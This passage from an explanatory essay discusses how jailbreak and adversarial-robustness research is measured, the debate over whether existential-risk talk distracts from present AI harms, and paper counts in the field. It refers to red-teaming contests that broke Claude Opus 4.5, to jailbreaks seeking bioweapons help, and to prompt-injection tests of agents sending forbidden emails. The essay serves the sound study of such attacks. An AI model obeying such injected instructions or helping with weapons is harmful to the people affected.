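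The last argument is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true on average but say that the worst case has barely improved. Later results from Gray Swan's second contest fit both claims. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rarely succeeded, but participants still made it fail in about a third of the scenarios. The lower average is a real improvement when the harm is a nuisance such as rude language, but the scenarios where the model failed matter more when one successful attack could help start an epidemic.

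Rando and colleagues propose that researchers say in each paper whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to understand why models fail. For a security problem, they can show that an attack causes obvious harm without measuring "harmfulness" exactly. To understand why models fail, they should pick a limited problem with a formal definition, so that others can check the result and build on it. Reviewers would then stop expecting a practical demonstration to be good science, or a toy problem to be realistic.

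In his newer research on software flaws, Carlini kept a goal as clear as making a classifier give the wrong label, but his newer work on jailbreaks for bioweapons has no such goal. Some prompt-injection tests are also easy to score, because a researcher can check whether an agent sent the forbidden email. How much a robustness researcher loses by moving to catastrophic risk therefore depends a good deal on which risk they choose.

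### Attempts to restore measurement

The replies from 2025 and 2026 mostly accept the diagnosis and try to fix the tests. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to measure one kind of harm at a time, using open models. Some collections of harmful requests, for instance, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. A model whose developer never tried to prevent this scores lower, even though no attacker has overcome a defense.

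*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must describe comparable quantities, and each test must measure the quantity it is supposed to. For example, a rate from one attempt per request and a rate from a thousand attempts may both be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't show which model is safer.

Other researchers have built shared tools. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), from Beyer's group, combines 12 attacks and 13 judges in one package and warns users when their settings differ from those of earlier work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the share of the judge's flags that people agree with. If the reported rate is 60% and people agree with half of the flags, the corrected rate is 30%. The study also offers a smaller set of requests on which judges are more consistent.

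In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* set out a standard procedure for comparing a model's behaviour with and without an attack. It covers only single prompts, so it leaves out long conversations and agents that act over many steps.

The last two efforts both gain reliability by giving up coverage, as image researchers did when they adopted the 8/255 limit. A set of easily judged requests will probably contain more explicit violence than subtle propaganda. If researchers then train models to do well on it, they may get the same result Gilmer and colleagues saw with images, where the best solutions to the toy problem did not carry over. The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Schwinn worked on three of the projects and several of his colleagues in Munich and Montreal worked on more than one.

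### Attention to present harms

Some critics think that work on catastrophic risk also takes society's attention away from current harms. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that people who study current harms start from civil and human rights, while those in AI safety start from "concern about fake scenarios". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote earlier in *AI Snake Oil* that the "bugbear of existential risk" should not detract from more immediate harms. Carlini quoted both books in his November 2025 essay to disagree with them.

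Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how concern about extinction might distract from other problems. Governments pass a limited number of laws, funders have limited money, and people copy each other's choices about what to worry about. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, problems such as surveillance and biased decisions will get fewer laws, less money and less attention. They compare extinction from AI with asteroid strikes, a real danger on which society spends little because other problems are more pressing. They would let research on extinction continue but rank it below harms that are already happening.

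Carlini concedes that there would be a good argument for choosing between the two if the number of safety researchers were fixed. He thinks it isn't, because he wants to recruit people who currently make models more capable. He also thinks researchers aren't interchangeable, so moving someone who is good at breaking software to work on discrimination in hiring would achieve little. Finally, he thinks progress against any harm from AI tends, for now, to help with the others.

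According to Carlini, Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the sentence and wishes he had not used the word "detract". He said this after talking for about three hours with Carlini and one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario. In Carlini's account, Kapoor took back a claim about distraction but did not say that he now finds extinction likely.

Carlini's reply is stronger for civil rights research than for existing safety work. The hours he moved to newer risks came from existing safety work, but he had never done the civil rights research that Bender and Hanna are mainly defending. His hope of recruiting from capability research is also still mostly unrealized, since his own rough counts of conference papers showed no shift towards safety.

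The two sides come closest to agreeing on policy. Richards and colleagues worry that limits on releasing open models, meant to prevent a rogue AI, could make it harder to keep AI companies transparent or to prevent monopolies. Carlini gives the example of requiring every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, which might help prevent extinction but would severely harm privacy. He agrees that the two goals could conflict like this in the future, though he thinks most sensible measures available today serve both.

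### Evidence on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which still concerned them more.

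This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a funder can't give the same money to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, also says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes also limited her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

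*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false, though it admits that distraction does happen. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't support a rule that broad.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the steps in the critics' argument. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk attracted money, critics would have to show that the money made anyone neglect current harms. They have a stronger case where technology executives talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation, but executives could resist regulation without mentioning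 extinction.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, in response to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of doomsday. Governments have sometimes addressed both. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The order counts against the strongest version of the claim that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, though one document can't show that no issue lost attention.

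### Whether the older research has shrunk

For years Carlini kept a public list of papers about adversarial examples. The list ended in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at the university has continued it using a program trained on the original list to identify relevant papers. By 1 September 2026 the program had found another 2,806 papers, roughly 245 a month, including 226 in August.

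The research has not collapsed, though these figures can't show whether it is growing or shrinking slightly. The way of choosing papers changed when Carlini stopped, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Waseda University's list also includes papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning, so work on images could be shrinking even if the total is steady. Still, the August titles include attacks on thermal cameras, defences for reading traffic signs, and adversarial training for object detection in aerial pictures. Papernot, one of the nine researchers who wrote the 2019 guide to testing defences, is listed there for a paper on evading and poisoning malware detection.

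There is less evidence on privacy. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up 28.8% from 992 in 2023, while extinction was getting far more public attention than before. But privacy is only one of the subjects in that total, and the conferences may have grown. The figures make it unlikely that researchers generally moved away from present harms, but they don't show whether research on membership inference also grew.

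Paper counts also can't show whether a field is losing its most skilled people. Carlini has broken defences that reviewers at leading conferences had accepted. If researchers with that skill spend half their time elsewhere, the number of papers could stay the same while more bad defences go unchallenged.
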